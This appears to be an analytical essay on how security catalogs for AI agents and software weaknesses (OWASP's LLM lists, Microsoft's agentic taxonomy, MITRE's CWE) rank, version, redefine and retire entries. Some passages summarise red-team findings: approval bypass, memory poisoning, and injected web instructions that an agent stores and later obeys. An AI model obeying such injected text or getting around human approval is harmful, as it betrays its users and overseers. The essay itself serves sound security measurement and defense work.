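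Some of the evidence doesn't closely match the entry it appears to support. Microsoft defines agentic supply chain compromise by its use of natural-language instructions, whereas traditional compromises deliver malicious code. The 336 malicious plugins included programs that stole credentials, and at least some of these were probably traditional malicious code. A CVE record for MCP software could also describe an ordinary programming error unrelated to poisoned tool descriptions. Both figures show that these products had serious security problems, but neither counts cases of the new failure mode.

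Microsoft reports that its red-team testers got around human approval at "very high frequency" and saw memory poisoning and prompt injection through outside content at "high frequency". The announcement doesn't give the number of engagements, attempts or successes, so "very high" could mean nine of ten products or 60 of 200 attempts. A reader also can't tell whether 60 of 200 would have counted only as "high".

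All three failures were already in version 1.0, so Microsoft's strongest results support its old entries better than its new ones. The announcement also doesn't identify which predictions red teaming falsified. Publishing them would help other editors, who may have copied the same entries.

Even exact counts would be hard to interpret without a record of what the testers tried. If red teams follow Microsoft's advice to test for all seven additions, they will probably find more of these failures next year simply because they look for them more often. To correct for this, a red team could publish three numbers for each entry: the number of products it tested, the number in which it tried to cause the failure, and the number in which it succeeded. An attacker could not learn how to repeat the test from these numbers.

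### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

For the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, OWASP tried to check expert opinion against public incident records. According to ReversingLabs, the 7,714 records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project leaders built classifiers, which found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records. The other 1,075, about 14 percent, could not affect the ranking.

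The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. The leaders chose these weights because the list is meant to reflect a consensus, and they didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They say a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differ widely.

To see how such weights decide a rank, suppose five risks each have two scores from 0 to 100, one for votes and one for incidents.

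| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score (75% votes, 25% incidents) | Rank by vote | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 75 + 5 = 80 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 + 17.5 = 77.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 45 + 15 = 60 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 37.5 + 7.5 = 45 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 40 | 100 | 30 + 25 = 55 | 5 | 4 |

Risk A stays first even though it has the fewest incidents, while E has the most and rises only one place. With these weights, a risk overtakes another only if its lead in incidents is more than three times its deficit in votes. E overtakes D because it trails by 10 points in the vote and leads by 70 in incidents. It stays behind C because it trails by 20 points in the vote and leads by only 40 in incidents. If incidents counted for 29 percent instead of 25, B would overtake A.

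The ranking also depends on how editors convert votes and incidents into scores. If each risk instead received five points for first place, four for second and so on, A and B would tie with four points each, and D and E would tie with two. Editors therefore need to publish both the conversion and the weights.

In OWASP's actual ranking, prompt injection resembles risk A. It finished first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts alone. Misinformation resembles risk E. It rose from ninth place to seventh, with practitioners ranking it near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident record.

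Some entries moved for reasons other than the incident data. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, which Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes to practitioners' concern about costs. Both the vote and the incident data supported the rise of excessive agency. Commentators disagree about which entry the vote and the incident data agree on most. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the two sources fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure, whereas a company that backs the project says in OWASP's announcement that the agreement is clearest for excessive agency.

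"Incidents" is also a loose word for what OWASP counted. Vulnerability databases mostly record product flaws, some of which may never have harmed anyone, while databases of AI harms record events. A chatbot's wrong answer is more likely to appear in a harms database, because there is often no specific flaw for a vendor to patch. The mix of databases could therefore have raised or lowered misinformation's rank, which OWASP could check by ranking the risks separately on each source.

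The counts also measure how often failures happened, not how much damage they did. A false bug report that wastes three hours and a stolen customer database each add one to the total. Mend.io interprets the data as showing that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but a frequency count can't establish that.

Finally, the scope of an entry affects its incident count. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for agents, reports that OWASP chose not to add thin new categories and instead put, for example, attacks hidden in images and audio under prompt injection and the substitution of a model file under supply chain. This keeps a ten-item list readable, but a broad entry can collect more incidents than a narrow one without being more dangerous. A fuller catalog could list the newer risks as narrower entries and add their counts to the broader entry's.

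### Whether good defenses explain the low count

The OWASP leaders attribute prompt injection's low count in the incident data to a "defense effect". In Infosecurity Magazine, they say teams work hard to stop it, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is possible. Suppose one company blocks 990 of 1,000 attempts, while another has no defenses and faces only ten. Both suffer ten incidents, but the first could suffer 1,000 without its defenses.

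However, an entry could also get a high vote and a low incident count because practitioners overrate the risk. Invicti therefore goes too far when it says that the low counts "mean the defenses are working". If editors accept that explanation without testing it, they can use it to keep any popular entry at the top of the ranking.

Some evidence counts against the defense effect, at least as a complete explanation. Practitioners ranked sensitive information disclosure second, and companies presumably defend against it too, yet it still appears prominently in the incident record. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving prompt injection faster than models are getting better at detecting it. Companies may still prevent many incidents through the system around the model, by limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

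The low count could also come from how OWASP sorted the records. If hidden instructions cause an assistant to send out private files, prompt injection is the attack and sensitive information disclosure is the result. A classifier that assigns only one label might label the record as disclosure. CVE may also miss attacks that exploit a general property of language models, as NVIDIA has argued.

Different data would help separate these explanations.

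| Data to collect | If defenses suppress incidents | If practitioners overrate the risk | If records are filed under the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and successes in company logs | Many attempts, few successes | Few attempts, or little damage when they succeed | More successes than the prompt injection count suggests |
| Incident rates in well and poorly defended products with similar use | Much higher in the poorly defended products | Low in both | Clearer differences once analysts count the route |
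| A sample of OWASP's records, recoded for both route and result | Prompt injection remains rare | Prompt injection remains rare | Prompt injection becomes much more common |

Recoding is the easiest test because OWASP already has the records. Two people could independently recode a random sample of 300. If prompt injection were the route in 20 percent of the sample, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, precise enough to show whether the original labels had missed most of the cases. Comparing defended and undefended products would take more work because companies often add defenses to the products that attackers already target.

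Microsoft's red teaming provides some evidence that prompt injection isn't simply overrated. Injection through outside content was the testers' most reliable way into deployed agents. This shows that skilled attackers can still succeed with it, though not how often criminals use it. Ranking prompt injection first is therefore probably reasonable, but the ranking rests on expert judgment and red teaming, and the defense effect remains a hypothesis.

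### What the CWE Top 25 formula measures

MITRE ranks software weaknesses without a vote. For the 2025 Top 25, it used 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula, which has three parts:

frequency score = (records for this weakness − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

severity score = (average severity for this weakness − lowest severity) / (highest severity − lowest severity)

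danger score = frequency score × severity score × 100

The severity figures come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In practice, frequency matters much more than severity, although the formula appears to give them equal influence.

Suppose the most common weakness has 5,001 records and the rarest has one, and that severity runs from 2 to 10. Weakness X has 2,501 records with an average severity of 6. Its frequency and severity scores are both 0.5, so its danger score is 25. Weakness Y has 251 records with an average severity of 9. Its severity score is 0.875 but its frequency score is 0.05, so its danger score is 4.4. Even if every record for Y had the maximum severity of 10, its danger score would be only 5.

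Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, tested MITRE's formula on 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019. They made top lists of every possible length and compared each with one list ranked only by frequency and another ranked only by severity. The formula's lists never differed from the frequency lists by more than three entries, but they differed from the severity lists by as many as 23. The formula's top 20 were the 20 most frequent weaknesses and included only one of the ten most severe.

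This happens because a few weaknesses have thousands of records and most have very few, whereas average severities are much closer together. The number of records therefore largely determines the order when the two measures are multiplied. Galhardo and colleagues also found a smaller problem, which is that MITRE scales average severities against the lowest and highest scores of individual vulnerabilities. Averages rarely reach those extremes, so severity has even less influence.

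The proposed formula takes the logarithm of the frequency twice and scales the result from 0 to 1, which greatly reduces the advantage of the most common weaknesses. It also scales average severity against the lowest and highest averages. In the invented example, the frequency scores become 0.96 for X and 0.80 for Y. If the severity scores stay the same, X gets a danger score of 48 and Y gets 70, which reverses their order.

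Whether that order is better depends on the purpose of the list. X has ten times as many records as Y, and someone planning a course for programmers might reasonably teach X first. MITRE says that the Top 25 should exclude both weaknesses that developers rarely introduce and common weaknesses with low impact. Its formula excludes the rare ones well but is less effective at excluding the low-impact ones. MITRE still used the same multiplication in 2025, five years after the criticism.

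Editors of an agent catalog can apply Galhardo and colleagues' test to any ranking by calculating the list with each component alone and counting how many entries change. They should tell readers if a component with an official weight of 50 percent almost never changes the order.

Other critics object that the Top 25 ranking leaves out whether attackers exploit the weaknesses. In a December 2025 message to a CWE mailing list, Joe Jarzombek pointed out that seven of the 25 had no entries in the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. One of the seven was cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a user's browser send an unwanted request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* lists it third. Operating system command injection ranked ninth, although Jarzombek counted 20 exploited vulnerabilities that resulted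 from it.

The problem with ranking only by known exploitation is the small number of records. MITRE publishes such a ranking separately and stops at ten entries. The weakness in eleventh place had only four records, and from there on a single record could change the order. An agent catalog with a few dozen confirmed incidents would have the same problem, so its editors should probably group entries into tiers instead of ranking each one exactly.

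Jarzombek also noted that five entries on the 2025 list were on the first list, from 2009, which vulnerability researchers agreed on without a scoring system. This is some evidence that expert consensus can identify lasting problems, but not that it can rank them correctly.

### How counting rules changed the 2025 Top 25

A weakness can also rise or fall in the ranking because the editors change how they count. Before 2025, MITRE converted every CWE label to the simplified view used by the National Vulnerability Database. If a record cited a more specific weakness outside that view, MITRE counted it under the nearest broader entry, or left it out if there was none. In 2025, MITRE began counting the labels without converting them.

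CWE-269, a broad entry for badly managed privileges, dropped out of the Top 25 in 2025. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), it had 219 records under the new method, but would have had 633 if MITRE had also counted the records of its more specific child entries, such as the 88 for CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges). MITRE thinks the old method would probably have kept CWE-269 on the list, so its removal isn't evidence that programmers got better at managing privileges.

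The new method made the list more specific. The number of classes fell from nine to five, and entries that MITRE discourages analysts from using received 5 percent of the labels in the list, down from 10 percent. But ranking parents and children separately means that splitting an entry can push all its parts down the list. A catalog should also publish totals for the parent, at least for the first edition after a split.

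One contributor can also have a large effect on the ranking. MITRE found that an organization with 1,884 records in the group selected for review often cited both a specific weakness and its broader parent. The formula counts every label, so these duplicates considerably inflated the broader entries. MITRE removed the parent whenever the organization had also cited the specific weakness.

That group held 9,468 records, about a quarter of the data, with labels that seemed too broad or otherwise doubtful. MITRE asked the 281 organizations that had published them to check the labels, and used a language model to suggest more specific ones. It got answers on 2,459 records. The rest depended on MITRE's own partial review or kept their original labels. This took a mature program several months, and maintainers who rely on automatic classifiers for an agent catalog should plan for similar work before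 they publish a ranking.

### An admission rule that records the evidence

Editors can admit an entry on the basis of a single good demonstration, but they should use a different kind of evidence to rank it above another entry. Some catalogs already label their evidence, as ATLAS does with its maturity levels. Globaia's *53 Ways This Could Go Wrong*, a catalog of AI failures, grades entries from "demonstrated" to "observed" to "merely projected".

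The ATLAS scale treats real attacks as the most mature evidence, while the Globaia scale puts demonstrations above observations. Neither order works for every failure, because testers can demonstrate an attack that no criminal has used, and an agent can delete a real database in circumstances that nobody manages to reproduce. It is better to record each kind of evidence separately than to combine them in one grade.

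| Kind of evidence | What the editors must record | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | How the failure would happen, in what systems, and what result would count against it | A provisional entry with a review date |
| Demonstrated | A run in which testers caused the failure, with the numbers of attempts and successes | A full entry, but no claim about how common it is |
| Observed | A dated incident in ordinary use, with enough detail to rule out neighboring entries | A full entry |
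| Measured | Incidents compared with the amount of use, and the coders' agreement on the labels | A rank based on frequency |

A new entry should also require at least one case that no existing entry describes adequately. If the case fits an existing entry but calls for a different defense, the editors can add a narrower entry beneath it. Expert votes should have their own field, with the date and number of voters. They can help a company decide which entries to address first, but they aren't evidence that a projected failure has occurred.

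Provisional entries are worth keeping because some failures would do serious damage the first time they occurred, and others are hard to detect. The review date prevents a guess from becoming permanent simply because nobody questions it. At the review, editors should ask whether anyone has tried to cause the failure. Two years without a demonstration is weak evidence against the entry if nobody tried, but stronger evidence if several competent teams tried and could not produce it.

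The evidence discussed above would give three familiar entries quite different records.

| Entry | Demonstrated | Observed in ordinary use | Measured rate | Status under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes, at "high frequency" in Microsoft's tests | Yes, though OWASP's data put it outside the top ten | None | Full entry; rank rests on votes |
| Session context contamination | Yes, in Microsoft's tests, without counts | No case in Microsoft's announcement | None | Full entry once Microsoft publishes a run with counts |
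| Inter-agent trust escalation | No specific result in Microsoft's announcement | No case in Microsoft's announcement | None | Provisional |

Microsoft may have unpublished results that would qualify inter-agent trust escalation for a full entry. It could publish a short description of one run, without the product's name or the exact messages, and report how many attempts its testers made. Other editors could then judge the entry on that evidence instead of relying on Microsoft's reputation.

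## Revising a catalog without breaking the records that use it

After a year or two, a catalog's identifiers appear in many places its editors have never seen. Analysts tag incidents with them, testers name test cases after them, and dashboards count findings by them. They may also appear in contracts. According to *OWASP LLM01*, an article from the software company SoftwareSeni, insurers and corporate buyers' questionnaires use OWASP's list for language-model applications as a baseline.

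A revision can damage the records that use a catalog in several ways. If the editors rename a field in the data file, a program that reads the file may stop working or carry on with an empty list. If they give an old number to a different risk, nobody can tell which risk a stored label with that number refers to. A wider definition can raise an entry's count even if agents behave as before, and a new link between a broad entry and a narrow one can move cases from one total to another. A program that stops working is the least harmful of these problems because somebody notices it.

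### How MITRE released CWE 5.0

CWE 5.0 mostly changed how MITRE stores information about weaknesses. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), MITRE announced the changes on September 3, eight weeks before the release, and published a draft of the new file format (Schema 8.0) with sample data. It warned users again on October 5. On October 28 it released version 5.0 and version 4.21, a parallel update for tools that still need the old format.

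Users needed the warning because some of the changes break existing programs. MITRE renamed the "Category" element to "Grouping" and changed the namespace, a label that forms part of the full name of every element in the file. A program that looks for categories under the old names will find none. It might report an error or just show a chart with no categories.

The new format can also hold more detail. The Dimensions field records which aspects of a weakness an entry describes. Editors can also attach dimensions to a link between two entries, for example to show that a child entry names a more specific resource than its parent. A new type of link, Overlaps, marks the uncommon case in which weaknesses partly overlap. This would be useful in agent catalogs, where overlaps are common. Coders would know that two labels can both be right, and anyone adding up counts would know where the same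 case might be counted twice.

In version 4.21, much of this information appears only as notes or in a reduced form. People can still read it, but software can't easily sort or filter by it. MITRE encourages users to move to 5.0, though its announcements give no date for ending the 4.x releases. The maintainers of a small agent catalog probably can't support two formats for years, so they should announce an end date for the old format when they announce the new one.

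MITRE has also made it easier to see when an entry changed. Editors can now attach a CWE version and date to any note, and in April 2026 they filled in the missing versions and dates for changes made before version 4.14. An analyst with an old record can use this history to determine which wording applied when the record was written. An agent catalog should keep such a history from its first release, since it is much harder to reconstruct later.

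### What the change counts mean

MITRE's summary of version 5.0 lists 16 new weaknesses, 3 deprecated ones, 1,179 entries with major changes, 9 with only minor changes and 259 unchanged. About four in five existing entries had a major change, but that doesn't necessarily mean MITRE rewrote most of the catalog.

The figure is so high because MITRE uses "major" very broadly. Its change reports ignore spacing and count a change as minor if it affects only capitalization or punctuation. Almost everything else is major, so a new reference counts as much as a new definition. The long-deprecated CWE-1 counts only because MITRE edited its mapping note. Groupings such as CWE-19 count because their type is no longer "Category" and their mapping notes changed. If the same is true of all 387 groupings and 64 deprecated entries that CWE had before the release, they account for about 450 of the 1,179.

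MITRE calls a major change "important" if it affects an entry's name, description or relationships, because these are critical to its meaning. Roughly 630 entries had important changes in version 5.0. That is a better guide, but it still includes changes that wouldn't affect how anyone classifies a vulnerability. The name of CWE-120, for instance, changed only because MITRE dropped the nickname "Classic Buffer Overflow". (This can still cause trouble for a dashboard that groups records by name, which would now show two rows for the same weakness. It is safer to store the number and look up the name.)

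The label also leaves out some changes that affect classification. Mapping notes state whether analysts may assign an entry to a vulnerability, but they are not among the critical fields. If MITRE changed an entry from allowed to discouraged, analysts would start filing similar cases under other entries, but the change wouldn't count as important.

A change to a catalog can be important by MITRE's definition without changing any vulnerability's correct label. All nine major changes in CWE version 4.19.1 were of this kind. MITRE published that unscheduled release on January 21, 2026, after putting some incorrect relationships in the view that lists the 2025 Top 25. *Differences between Version 4.19 and Version 4.19.1* lists nine entries whose relationships changed: four weaknesses that left the view, four that joined it, and the view itself.

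A company that used the faulty view to calculate how many of its vulnerabilities came from the Top 25 would have counted four weaknesses that were not on the list and missed four that were. MITRE was right to publish the correction by itself, because users could install it without checking for other changes.

MITRE's older change reports gave a separate total for important changes. *Differences between Version 2.4 and Version 2.5* lists 57 important changes among 75 major ones, and *Differences between Version 1.8 and Version 1.8.1* lists 31 among 105. Among MITRE's more recent reports, *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* covers an ordinary release, and *Differences between Version 3.4 and Version 3.4.1* covers a small one.

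| CWE version | Entries with major changes | Of these, important | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8.1 | 105 | 31 | 697 |
| 2.5 | 75 | 57 | 843 |
| 3.4.1 | 6 | No total in the summary | 1,183 |
| 4.16 | 66 | No total in the summary | 1,361 |
| 4.19.1 | 9 | 9 | 1,438 |
| 4.20 | 128 | No total in the summary | 1,310 |
| 5.0 | 1,179 | About 630 | 259 |

Users most need to know how many of their old cases would now get a different entry, and they can't work that out from any of these totals.

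### Numbers that encode rank

CWE numbers don't indicate rank, so MITRE can reorder the Top 25 every year without changing what any number means. OWASP numbers the risks in its list for language-model applications by rank, so a new ranking gives old numbers to different risks. According to Invicti's comparison of the 2025 and 2026 editions, eight of the ten numbers changed meaning, and only prompt injection (LLM01) and sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) kept theirs.

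OWASP has changed the meaning of LLM06 more than once. A draft of the first list (OWASP, 2023) used the code for permission issues, the *LLM Top 10 2023-24* used it for sensitive information disclosure, and the *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* used it for excessive agency.

| Edition | What LLM06 means | Number for excessive agency |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft (0.5) | Permission issues | LLM08 |
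| 2023-24 | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM08 |
| 2025 | Excessive agency | LLM06 |
| 2026 | Unbounded consumption | LLM03 |

OWASP's full identifiers include the year, as in LLM06:2025, which removes the ambiguity if people copy the whole identifier. But one online bibliography tags Wilson's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* (2025) with all ten numbers and no year.

A record's date doesn't show which edition its author used. OWASP says people downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, so some teams probably switched at once. But in mid-2026, CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* still explained the 2023 list and suggested that teams use its names in their risk registers. A finding tagged "LLM06" that summer could mean any of three things, depending on the edition.

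A hypothetical company shows how this creates a false trend. Every quarter, its testers find 30 cases of excessive agency, 10 supply chain problems and 6 cases of unbounded consumption. They record only the category number for each finding, without the edition year. In the first quarter they use only the 2025 edition. In the second they use the 2026 edition for half of the findings of each type, and in the third they use it for all of them.

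| Quarter | Edition in use | Findings tagged LLM03 | Findings tagged LLM06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2025 | 10 (supply chain) | 30 (excessive agency) |
| Second | Half each | 20 (5 supply chain, 15 excessive agency) | 18 (15 excessive agency, 3 unbounded consumption) |
| Third | 2026 | 30 (excessive agency) | 6 (unbounded consumption) |

A manager who knows the 2025 list would conclude that excessive agency had fallen by 80 percent and that supply chain problems had tripled. The company might stop work on agents' permissions and investigate its suppliers, although nothing had changed. A steady decline over three quarters is also less likely to raise suspicion than a sudden drop. If the testers wrote the name of the risk in the finding, a script can repair most of the labels, but otherwise someone has to reread the findings.

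A contract can go wrong in the same way. A buyer who required controls for "LLM06" in a 2025 contract wanted limits on what an agent may do, but in 2026 the supplier could point to a cap on computing costs instead. The contract should give the catalog's edition and the risk's name as well as its number.

OWASP could avoid the problem by giving each risk a permanent identifier and printing the rank in a separate column. This would take very little work, and readers would still have a ranked list of ten. The best time to change the agentic list (ASI01 to ASI10) would be before a second edition reorders it, since other organizations have already started to reuse its entries.

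### How a definition drifts

A permanent number doesn't protect existing records if the definition behind it changes. Prompt injection has been LLM01 since the 2023 list, but the entry now covers more. CrowdStrike's explanation of the 2023 list describes an attacker who uses crafted input to push a model away from its intended behavior. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 2026 definition as covering input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor, as long as it changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend. The 2025 edition had already allowed for accidental injection.

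Suppose a pharmacy's assistant is instructed to put a dosage warning in every answer, but leaves it out when a customer types "just the number, please". This is prompt injection under the newer description of LLM01 but not under the older one, because there was no attacker. If an analyst adopts the new wording, the LLM01 count goes up even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

Invicti also reports that the 2026 prompt injection entry covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. Suppose an agent saves an instruction from a malicious web page in March and obeys it in May. An analyst using the 2025 list might reasonably have filed this under data and model poisoning, but with the 2026 list would probably choose prompt injection, raising that count and lowering the one for poisoning.

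Widening the definition is reasonable because limiting what an agent can do without approval helps against careless users as well as attackers, and a developer may not care which caused the problem. But the number and name stayed the same, so someone comparing data from two different years has no sign that the definition changed.

OWASP was more open about changing another entry. When it extended system prompt leakage to cover other hidden material, such as tool descriptions and retrieved policy text, it renamed the entry "hidden context exposure", so people can see from the name that its scope is wider. Renaming prompt injection would be a mistake because so many people know the term, but OWASP could publish a short list of example cases that the new definition adds or removes.

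Editors can reword a definition without causing drift. If analysts would already have filed an instruction hidden in an image under prompt injection, mentioning images only makes the definition clearer. Editors can check whether a rewording changes how cases are classified by having coders apply both versions to some old cases.

### A rule for version numbers

Users should be able to tell from a version number whether they need to recheck their old records. CWE's version numbers don't allow this. Versions 3.4.1 and 4.19.1 each changed a handful of entries, while 1.8.1 had more major changes than 2.5 or 4.16. OWASP's version numbers don't allow it either. According to Respan, the 2026 edition is "version 1.0", although it is the third edition of the list.

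The rule proposed here depends on whether any past case would now get a different entry.

| Part of the number that changes | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First (2.3.1 to 3.0.0) | At least one case now belongs under an entry that conflicts with its old label | Prompt injection no longer requires an attacker |
| Second (2.3.1 to 2.4.0) | Every old label is still correct, but some cases could have a more specific one | The editors add an entry for coding agents beneath an existing broader entry |
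| Third (2.3.1 to 2.3.2) | No case would get a different label | The editors add references or repair a view |

When editors add an entry, only the second number of the version should change if the new entry fits entirely inside one existing entry and its cases still count toward that entry's total. If the new entry takes cases from two unrelated entries, the first number should change because some old labels become wrong. The first number should also change if editors withdraw an entry that people have used.

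The file format should have its own version number. MITRE already numbers CWE's format separately, but it moved to CWE 5.0 and Schema 8.0 together. Under the proposed rule, renaming categories would have changed only the schema number. The first number of CWE's version would still have changed, because the three deprecations mean that some past cases need a new entry.

Version 4.19.1 fits the third row because no vulnerability needed a new label. But the faulty view could have produced wrong totals, so release notes for this kind of correction should list the totals that users need to recalculate.

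Editors can apply the rule by keeping a set of past cases to test revisions on. Before each release, two people classify the cases using the new text and quote the wording that led them to change any earlier classification. This helps separate the effect of the revision from ordinary disagreement. The set should include a random sample as well as cases near the boundaries between entries, where changes are most likely to show up.

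If 200 randomly chosen cases all keep their labels, as many as about 1.5 percent of all cases (3 divided by 200) could still change labels. In a collection the size of OWASP's 7,714 incident records, that would be about 115 cases.

Almost any substantial rewording will change how some case is classified, so the first number in the version might change with every release and users would stop paying attention to it. Editors can limit this by saving changes of meaning for one release a year and publishing corrections whenever they are ready. They can also give each entry its own revision number, so a company that uses only five entries could check just those five.

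### Measuring the break in a time series

When editors change what an entry covers, counts from before and after aren't directly comparable. Users can estimate how much the change shifted the counts and adjust for it. The work this takes depends on what changed.

When only the counting rule changes, software can recalculate the figures from the stored labels. MITRE did this for CWE-269, working out how many records the entry would have had under the old rule. The share of Top 25 labels that went to discouraged entries roughly halved in 2025. It still fell when MITRE counted the old way, so the new rule can't explain the whole drop.

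If the definition changed, people have to reread some of the cases. Suppose a company recorded 1,000 incidents in each of two years. It tagged 200 as prompt injection in the first year, when its definition required an attacker, and 300 in the second, after it dropped that requirement. Its dashboard shows a rise of 50 percent, some or all of which could come from the new definition.

To find out how much of the rise is real, the company draws 200 incidents at random from the first year. Coders who can't see the original labels classify each incident twice, once under each definition.

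| | New definition: injection | New definition: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition: injection | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Old definition: something else | 18 | 142 | 160 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The new definition adds 18 cases and removes 2, a net gain of 16, or 8 percent of the sample. At that rate, it would add about 80 cases across all 1,000 incidents, raising the first year's count from 200 to about 280. The rise from 280 to 300 is only 7 percent.

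Even that small rise is uncertain. The margin of error depends on the 20 cases that changed label. It is about 1.96 × √(20 − 16²/200), or 8.5 cases, in the sample, which scales up to about 42 in 1,000 incidents. The first year's count under the new definition could therefore be from about 240 to 320, so the company has no good evidence that prompt injection became more common.

The coders need to apply both the old and the new definition because people disagree about labels even when the catalog hasn't changed. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) shows that the security company VulnCheck and government analysts agreed on only 25 of 42 weakness labels. Comparing the coders' new labels with the original ones would mix this disagreement with the effect of the new definition. It would also be sensible for half the coders to start with the old definition and half with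 the new one, with a few weeks between rounds so that they remember less of what they decided.

A random sample works badly for rare entries. If an entry covers 1 percent of incidents, a sample of 200 incidents will contain about two of its cases. The company should instead reread all the cases under that entry and its closest neighbors, plus a random sample of the rest. It then has to weight the results so that the heavily sampled entries don't count for too much.

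Language models can help find cases that might move. MITRE's *2025 Methodology* (2025) describes a tool, built by Chris Madden of Yahoo, in which a language model with access to the whole of CWE suggested labels for the 2025 ranking. A company could use a similar tool to correct its archive, but the coders who measure the break shouldn't see the suggestions.

Some old records won't contain enough information to apply the new definition. If a company saved only the text of its agents' conversations, nobody can tell whether an image contained hidden instructions. Coders should mark these cases as unknown. The company can then calculate the result twice, counting none of the unknown cases as prompt injection the first time and all of them the second time.

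Recoding also can't correct for changes in how many incidents get a label. The share of CVE records for which the publishing organization named a weakness rose from 53 percent in MITRE's 2024 dataset to 67 percent in 2025. If a company starts labeling more of its incidents, most counts will go up even if the definitions stay the same, so it should also report each entry's share of labeled incidents.

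The company should keep the original labels and store the new ones in a separate field with the catalog version. It can then chart both figures for the first year, 200 under the old definition and about 280 under the new one, and leave a gap in the line where the definition changed.

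## Retiring, merging and splitting entries

Sometimes editors need to retire an entry because it duplicates another, mixes several failures or describes something that never happens. By then, analysts have usually filed cases under it, and those records will keep its number for as long as they exist.

If the editors delete the entry, people who find its number in an old report can't look up what it meant. Reusing the number for a different failure is worse, as the changing meanings of OWASP's LLM06 show. For CWE's groupings, MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) rules out reusing the number and calls for a placeholder to stay in the catalog. MITRE treats weaknesses the same way in practice. In version 2.5, for example, it withdrew two but removed no entries.

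### What a withdrawn entry's page should keep

CWE-613, "Insufficient Session Expiration", is a good example because analysts had used it for several different flaws. A session is the period during which a website remembers that someone has logged in. The table, based on the notes in MITRE's *Deprecated Entries*, shows the information that someone with an old record needs to find on the CWE-613 page.

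| What to keep | Why users need it | For CWE-613 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Shows whether old labels are likely to be wrong | Unclear, and used for several different weaknesses |
| Date and release | Explains why new cases stop | October 28, 2026, in version 5.0 |
| Last valid version | Shows which wording analysts followed | 4.20 |
| Successors, and how to choose between them | Lets analysts refile old cases | CWE-1463 if sessions last too long; CWE-1464 if logging out doesn't end them; CWE-384 if an attacker chose the session's identifier in advance |
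| Treatment of old labels | Prevents users from converting them all automatically | Reread each case |
| Last definition | Shows what the old label meant | No longer on the page |

MITRE provides most of this, but its pages for withdrawn weaknesses usually replace the old definition with a sentence about the withdrawal. Anyone who wants to know what CWE-613 covered in 2022 has to find an archived copy. An agent catalog should keep the last definition on the page and mark it as withdrawn.

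MITRE also prohibits analysts from assigning withdrawn entries to vulnerabilities. This is sensible when an entry was badly defined, because each new vulnerability assigned to it would add to the confusion.

### Why MITRE withdraws entries

Of the 67 entries MITRE has withdrawn, 39 were groupings or views, which organize weaknesses rather than describe them. MITRE withdrew many of the groupings because they added "unnecessary complexity and depth" to the view for developers. Some were catch-alls for technologies that had no entries of their own.

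The other 28 were weaknesses. The table sorts them by the main reason on each page, though a few pages give more than one.

| Main reason | Weaknesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another entry already covered it | 12 | CWE-443, HTTP response splitting, duplicated CWE-113 |
| Unclear, or several meanings in one entry | 7 | The name of CWE-458 suggested one problem and its description another |
| Too narrow | 5 | CWE-71 was a single Apple example of a general weakness involving file links |
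| Not a proper weakness | 3 | CWE-545 partly described legitimate programming |
| No documented cases | 1 | CWE-365, a race condition in a switch statement |

MITRE's change report lists three entries withdrawn in version 5.0: CWE-377, CWE-391 and CWE-613. Analysts had interpreted all three in different ways.

CWE-391, "Unchecked Error Condition", combined ideas from three older classifications. If a program tries to save a file to a full disk, it might never check the error code (CWE-252), it might catch the error and then do nothing (CWE-1069), or it might crash because it has no code to catch the error (CWE-248). Analysts could file all three under CWE-391, although a programmer would fix each differently. MITRE now suggests these three entries and two broader ones instead.

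The name of CWE-377, "Insecure Temporary File", didn't identify the mistake that made the file insecure. MITRE had already cited this phrase as an example of one name covering several weaknesses. The entry's page refers readers to missing maintenance notes and lists no successor, so an analyst with an old record would have to find a replacement without help. The analyst could use CWE-379 if the program created the file in a directory with loose permissions.

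CWE-365 is the most relevant case for agent catalogs, because it described a failure that nobody had observed. A switch statement chooses what a program does next according to a value. The entry described the risk that a program might compute this value twice and that something else could change it in between. In practice, every language computes it only once. MITRE thinks the entry probably came from a misreading of its source, which described a different problem that CWE-367 already covers. MITRE asked for public comments on March 31, 2022, and four weeks later withdrew the entry, which had been in the catalog for nearly sixteen years.

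### How rare withdrawal is

The figures below come from MITRE's change reports, including *Differences between Version 3.0 and Version 4.0*, *Differences between Version 3.3 and Version 3.4* and *Differences between Version 4.0 and Version 4.1*. The totals include withdrawn entries.

| CWE version | Date | Withdrawn entries | All entries | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | July 2013 | 14 | 940 | 1.5% |
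| 3.0 | November 2017 | 41 | 1,023 | 4.0% |
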